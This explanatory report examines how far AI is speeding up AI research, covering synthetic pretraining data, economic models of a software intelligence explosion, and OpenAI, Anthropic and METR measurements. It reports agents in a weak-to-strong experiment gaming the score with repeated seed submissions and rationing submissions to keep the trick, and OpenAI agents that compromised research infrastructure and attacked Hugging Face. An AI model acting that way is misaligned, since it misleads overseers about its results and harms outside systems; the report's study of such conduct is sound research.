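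XS.2 was a good small model but not a leading one. It solved 69.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing code, compared with 73.4% for a Qwen3.6 model of similar size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, XS.2 scored 35.7% and the Qwen model scored 51.5%.

### What the synthetic text contributed

Synthetic text made up about 13% of XS.2's pretraining mix, or roughly 3.9 trillion tokens. The team drew these from a pool of 4.4 trillion, so training rarely had to repeat a synthetic passage. Most of the pool consisted of rewritten web pages, scientific documents and code. The rest included textbooks, programming tasks, and mathematics problems converted into code.

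The main purpose was to reduce repetition. M.1 had trained on the same high-quality material too many times and stopped learning from it sooner than the team wanted. In smaller experiments, replacing some repeats with rewrites consistently helped, though Abdin warns against reading much into the exact numbers.

No published comparison isolates the synthetic text's effect on XS.2, because the team also changed the web data, the architecture and the mixture. The closest evidence is a test of AutoMixer's whole mixture on a 3-billion-parameter model. Compared with a human-designed mixture, it raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test AutoMixer had not optimized for, by 39% in relative terms. It lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 6.8%. According to AutoMixer's formulas, much of the improvement in programming came from synthetic and carefully selected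 code.

So the synthetic text probably did more to improve XS.2 than to speed up its development. It can save time later because the team can reuse the pool, which had grown to 6 trillion tokens by mid-2026.

### Why speeding up one step has a ceiling

Suppose that making data takes 40% of a cycle. This share is only an illustration, since Poolside doesn't publish the real one. If a fraction p of the cycle becomes s times faster, then

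speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

In a 35-day cycle, generating data would take 14 days and everything else 21. If data generation became ten times faster, it would take 1.4 days and the cycle 22.4, a speed-up of 1.56 times. A second tenfold improvement would save only about 1.3 more days. Even if generating data took no time, the cycle would still last 21 days, a speed-up of 1.67 times. Amdahl's law describes this limit.

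The gain is smaller still if the steps overlap. If a team writes its next dataset while its chips are training the current model, finishing the dataset early may save no time.

A later model comes close to testing the extreme case. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) describes a model trained on exactly the same pretraining data as its predecessor, so the team had almost no new pretraining data to make. It still took 60 days from the start of pretraining to release, on 4,096 chips. With 8 billion active parameters, the model needed about 2.7 times as much computation as XS.2 and used twice as many chips. By the estimate above, that would lengthen pretraining from about ten days to about two weeks. Most of the extra time probably went into post-training, where the team added new kinds of tasks and gave the agent longer to attempt them.

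Faster experiments run into the same limit. According to a company announcement in AI Magazine's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the West’s most capable open-weight model*, experiments that once took weeks now take under an hour. Even if that speedup is typical, which seems unlikely, one step has become several hundred times faster and the whole cycle still takes five to nine weeks.

### When gains compound

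The ceiling applies to a single cycle. If the finished model is also better at AI research, it can speed up every step of the next cycle, and the model from that cycle could speed up development further.

Economists' models of research help to show when such gains would build on each other. Imagine a developer with a fixed number of chips whose research is done entirely by AI. Software efficiency measures how much the developer can get out of those chips. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simplest model, two effects compete:

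1. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.
2. The easiest improvements are now gone, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one.

The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

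| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.38 times | 2 times | 1.74 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 19% more | The same | 13% less |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 28.5 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Time for all ten | 148 months | 60 months | 35 months |

The effects of small differences in r accumulate. When r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. AI still contributes to research when r is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

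The formula can't hold forever, because at r = 1.25 efficiency would double infinitely many times within about 46 months.

An experiment with Laguna S 2.1 shows on a small scale how improvements get harder to find. Poolside had the model optimize its own agent harness in an automated loop. By the ninth attempt, the model had made the harness 5.2% faster, and none of the next eleven attempts beat that. But a single program has a limited amount of waste to remove, while AI research as a whole can move on to new ideas.

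### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways for Epoch AI. They first compared the growth of software efficiency with the number of published papers, which they used as a measure of research effort. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was large and the estimates as a whole fell on both sides of 1.

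Their other method used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill gave computation two thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one third, based on their shares of spending. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, the growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, so

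r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is so close to 1 that a modest error in any of the figures could change the conclusion, and there are several likely sources of error:

- OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, including it would raise r. Counting only papers about language has a similar problem, because language models use ideas from computer vision.
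- The calculation assumes a steady rate of software progress, but the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.
- Economists developed the model for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it on effort that grows a thousandfold in a few years.
- The model treats a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. A million copies of GPT-2 would not have produced GPT-4.

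These estimates therefore can't rule out an explosion or show that one is likely.

### Does computation for experiments limit the loop?

The simplest model also leaves out the chips that AI research needs for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a version in which research effort depends on both researchers and computation. With two thirds of the weight on computation and a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This divides the effective value of r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. With the OpenAI figures, each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last.

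Even this version may be too optimistic, because it lets extra researchers make up for any shortage of chips. If research can't progress beyond some point without more experiments, adding researchers eventually stops helping, whatever the value of r.

People who do this research mostly agree that computation is the main constraint. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast. That would provide 900 times as much research labour, with separate chips to run the copies. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Giving labour one third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill do, implies a speed-up of 900^(1/3), or about 10 times.

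The agreement is reassuring but weak evidence. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and considers their views most representative of people who already expected fast progress.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could keep accelerating even though training is slow and experiments need a lot of computation. Their main reason is that better algorithms have historically reduced the computation needed for both experiments and training runs. If software efficiency doubles, a developer can repeat last year's experiments with half the computation. The number of experiments it can run on the same chips then grows along with the supply of researchers.

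Much of the disagreement is about how large a model researchers need to test an idea. If small models are enough, efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, so hardware limits research less. But if the test models have to be nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment takes up much of the available hardware, and developers tend to use efficiency gains to make the best models better.

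AutoMixer supports the optimistic view. By the same rule of thumb as before, training its 60 small models took at most 2% of the computation for XS.2, and the mixture it chose also worked in a model six times larger. Tests to set the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, took more computation. The team trained models at four sizes with up to 480 billion tokens each, and the six largest runs alone would have used about 7% as much computation as XS.2.

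The interviewed researchers saw similar possibilities. Small experiments are often limited more by programming time than by computation, so AI could run many more of them. It could also catch subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and choose better questions. The researchers disagreed about how much this would help, partly because some methods work only in large models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback improves GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

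Recent results from Magic, a small AI company, support both sides. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic's model predicted unseen code and research papers as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model did, though it was trained with about 50 times less computation. The training run cost around $500,000. The gain came from tens of changes, and Magic tested each one on three models, the largest of which used about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. A developer with few chips can evidently find large improvements.

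But the team also found that many changes that help tiny models don't help large ones, so it tested at several scales and still did a full-scale run every few months. Those full-scale runs got smaller during 2026, with September's using less than half as much computation as the one early in the year. September's run still used more than twice as much as the late-2024 model, even though the team's method had become about 500 times more efficient since then. Some of that gain was catching up, since the 2024 method was 6 to 24 times less efficient than those behind the open models in the comparison.

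### Buying data with computation

Better training data is another possible way around the limit. One researcher Forethought interviewed suggested organizing many AI workers to produce better work together than any could alone, then training the next model to imitate that work. That model would then produce still better data. Autodata does something similar on a small scale when it spends several rounds of computation on each question.

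When the number of chips is fixed, generating this data leaves fewer of them for experiments. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 3 billion active parameters could write 4.4 trillion tokens with about 5% of the computation that XS.2's pretraining took. A model the size of M.1 would need about 38% to write the same amount. A developer can spread this computation over several models by using the same data for all of them, as Poolside has done.

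Ho and Whitfill, by contrast, would consider an explosion less likely if most past software progress turned out to have come from better data. How much less likely should depend on whether models can produce that data themselves, which is easiest where the data can be checked exactly. In robotics or biology, a model may have to wait for a physical experiment, and one interviewed researcher thought AI labour might be best spent on building laboratories that give faster feedback.

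On present evidence, a fixed supply of chips would probably slow the loop considerably, but Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction is too uncertain to show that the loop would stop. They propose randomly assigning amounts of computation to research teams and measuring each team's progress. They would also test which improvements found in small models still work in large ones. Only a few developers have enough chips to run the second experiment at full scale.

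## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

Ho and Whitfill had to use public figures, such as OpenAI's spending and staff numbers, to estimate whether improvements in AI research build on each other. Evidence from inside two leading companies came in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use AI agents, and Anthropic let METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, examine its internal data. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025, mostly because of AI. The published figures don't separate the effect of model-written training data from that of agents that write code or run experiments.

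### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time was below human time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, and notes that this total includes agents that run at the same time and agents that other agents start. Ten agents that each spend an hour on the same bug would count as ten hours. The figure shows how heavily researchers use agents, but is weak evidence of how much research gets done.

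Researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and it rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that the available computing power also grew significantly. That growth would probably have led to more experiments even without Codex.

A more useful measure is how often agents finish what researchers ask them to do. OpenAI had an AI agent classify tasks as successes or failures, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the latest six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

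OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, counts tasks that agents completed without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

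Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use agents very heavily, with spending of up to $23,000 a day.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves, because a researcher has to explain and check each task whether or not the agent succeeds. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and spends 20 minutes explaining and checking each one, or 3.3 hours in total. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves 6.9 hours of work, so the net saving is 3.6 hours. At 46%, the net saving is 10.5 hours, and the ten tasks take the researcher about 19.5 hours instead of 30. This assumes that failed attempts are worthless, which is probably too pessimistic, since a researcher can often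 correct an agent that goes wrong.

The success rates in the September report leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so they could be far from the true rates. If 300 of 1,000 tasks clearly succeeded, 300 clearly failed and the other 400 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. OpenAI also dropped data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

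Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate can stay steady despite real progress. If they keep for themselves the tasks that agents do badly, the rate overstates how much of AI research agents could do. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

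### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

OpenAI measured what its agents do. METR tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster as a result.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

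The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores grew before and after October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a 1.9-fold acceleration would mean they rose by 19 points in the following year.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
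| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

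The result also depends on internal models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could mean that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the latest internal models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

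### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's models can improve faster because it buys more chips, hires more people or finds a better training method. Lorica reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training computation. METR thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, and everything else would have added the remaining 0.2.

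New training methods have sped up AI progress before. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes much of that acceleration. The estimated twofold speed-up would be in addition to it, and also applies to well-specified tasks.

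METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

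The public evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the 80% figure rests almost entirely on METR's judgment. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its staff saw far more than anyone else outside Anthropic. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

### When "less than two" means 1.97

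According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated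 from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody can measure the acceleration of AI research precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2, and METR's own estimates range from about 1.3 to 3.

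In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks can exaggerate progress if developers train for them. Another way to check progress is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a common measure for all developers and publishes OpenAI's own record. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training.

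The first two columns below use figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column is e^(−L), the typical probability that a model with loss L gives to the correct next token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
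| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new rate.

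This is strong evidence that pretraining has improved, and it supports the title claim of Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The scaling formula that Kang and colleagues used predicts a smaller gain from each further addition of data, so if data increases steadily, the loss should fall more slowly over time.

The exact ratio is less reliable. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and a straight line fits the early years poorly. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but it fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone.

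The record also doesn't show why the loss fell. More computation, better algorithms and better data would all lower it. The choice of test text may also have lowered the loss. If OpenAI's agents wrote much of the code in the test set, newer models trained on similar agent-written code would predict it more accurately. The synthetic biographies in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment became easier to predict in a similar way, though that experiment's test text changed every round, while OpenAI's is fixed.

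### Nine agents and one research problem

Company-wide figures reflect many causes. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which agents researched a single problem whose results could be scored numerically. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Developers may face this problem when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

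The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat answers. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A score of 0.23 would mean a student taught by the weak teacher was right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

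Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got no higher than 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each had its own workspace, but they shared findings on a forum and could use one another's code.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The people tuned published methods, while the agents could also invent new ones and had many more working hours. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scores came from the same test set as the final result. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. Strict limits of around ten submissions suppressed such tricks, but under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the tricks.

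The agents found other shortcuts in mathematics and programming. In one test, they had to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and they found that the most common answer was usually correct. In programming, they identified which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right, a shortcut much like the one Li and colleagues' judge model had learned. Wen and colleagues therefore used mathematics and programming only to test whether methods found on the chat task also worked elsewhere.

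The best method worked on both mathematics and programming, and a second worked on mathematics but not on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, the score rose by only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. They suspect they did not draw out the model's knowledge well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to compare answers.

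People still played an important role by giving each agent a different direction to explore. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, and progressed more slowly.

The experiment shows that agents can do useful research when they can use an exact score to check whether an idea worked. It is much weaker evidence about large models, where the one method tested brought no clear gain.

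### What the figures show about training data

None of these sources gives a figure for model-written data. OpenAI's September report sorts agents' work into six categories devised by Epoch AI, and counts datasets together with code under "build". It has no separate number for building datasets, writing training tasks or generating synthetic text. The published accounts of METR's assessment don't separate these activities either, and MiniMax's estimate of how much of one team's workload M2.7 handles doesn't, though that work includes preparing data.

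OpenAI's counts probably leave out much of the data that models write. The counts cover coding agents, and a model isn't working as a coding agent when it rewrites web pages or makes attempts during reinforcement learning. But better data could explain part of the rise in Anthropic's benchmark index and the fall in OpenAI's loss. It is also unclear how a gain from data would be counted in METR's 80%. If people design a pipeline and a model fills it with training tasks, both deserve some of the credit.

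Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring agents' effect on model-written data, because the weak teacher that wrote the labels was itself a model. Several of the agents' methods changed which labels the student learned from. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's grouping of similar texts, and recovered 0.75 of the gap. Another estimated when the weak teacher was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels, recovering 0.78. This is good evidence that agents can improve a small set of model-written labels, but it doesn't show how much time they save in developing a large model.

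In a different test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Writing an evaluation is similar to writing a training task, but these models had no clear target, whereas the agent in Autodata could keep trying until two solvers' scores met a rule. Models seem much better at producing tasks within a system that people have designed than at deciding which tasks are worth having.

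A developer could isolate the effect of data by training two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on data generated by its newest model and the other on data generated by its previous model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a comparison.

### Will progress keep accelerating?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because progress also depends on computation. Suppose software and growing training computation used to contribute one unit each to progress. If the total doubles to four and computation still contributes one, software must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this multiple.

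Experiments need computation as well as labour, so speeding up software progress threefold takes more than three times the labour. How much more depends on the weight given to labour in research. Cotra gives it half, while Ho and Whitfill gave it a third.

| Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed, with a weight of one half | Labour needed, with a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
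| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |

Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits this estimate well, but such reports are unreliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants thought AI had made them 3 times as fast at the median, but that it had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR had reasons to suspect that even the value estimates were too high.

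If the speed-up keeps building on itself, a simple extrapolation by Cotra leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz expects something similar if nobody intervenes, and METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, forecasts that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In November, every contributor to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast came to expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

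Tom Davidson, who wrote with Eth on the same question in 2025, is less sure that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the loop into three steps:

1. **Better models provide more research labour.** This effect now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought.
2. **More labour produces more research, even with a fixed number of chips.** The twofold speed-up rules out the view that computation was already a hard limit, but the limit could still appear later.
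3. **More research produces better models.** The evidence here is only slightly more favourable than before.

Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but thinks the evidence could support or count against an intelligence explosion. This seems the best interpretation of METR's results. One year of faster progress is weak evidence of what will happen once labour is plentiful and experiments are scarce. Companies have also been adding chips throughout, so no one has yet observed the feedback loop with a fixed supply of chips.

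Large increases in the amount of code can also be misleading. One concern in a discussion of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's figures is that easier coding lets a team test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The extra ideas may include many that the team would once have skipped as unpromising. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models still fall short on open-ended tasks and called for much more work on measuring them.

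### What the companies say about slowing down

OpenAI acknowledges in its September report that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. It also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Pachocki hopes sharing pretraining loss will provide a scientific basis for "future pacing efforts". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down.

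OpenAI has already paused part of the loop once, stopping some training after its AI launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs training environments. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, while other research continued.

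A second restriction shows how hard it is to limit the loop by restricting one model. On 7 August, OpenAI began requiring a more secure environment for all work with its Astra model because it had seen early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computation used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But computation for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline, so total use in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.
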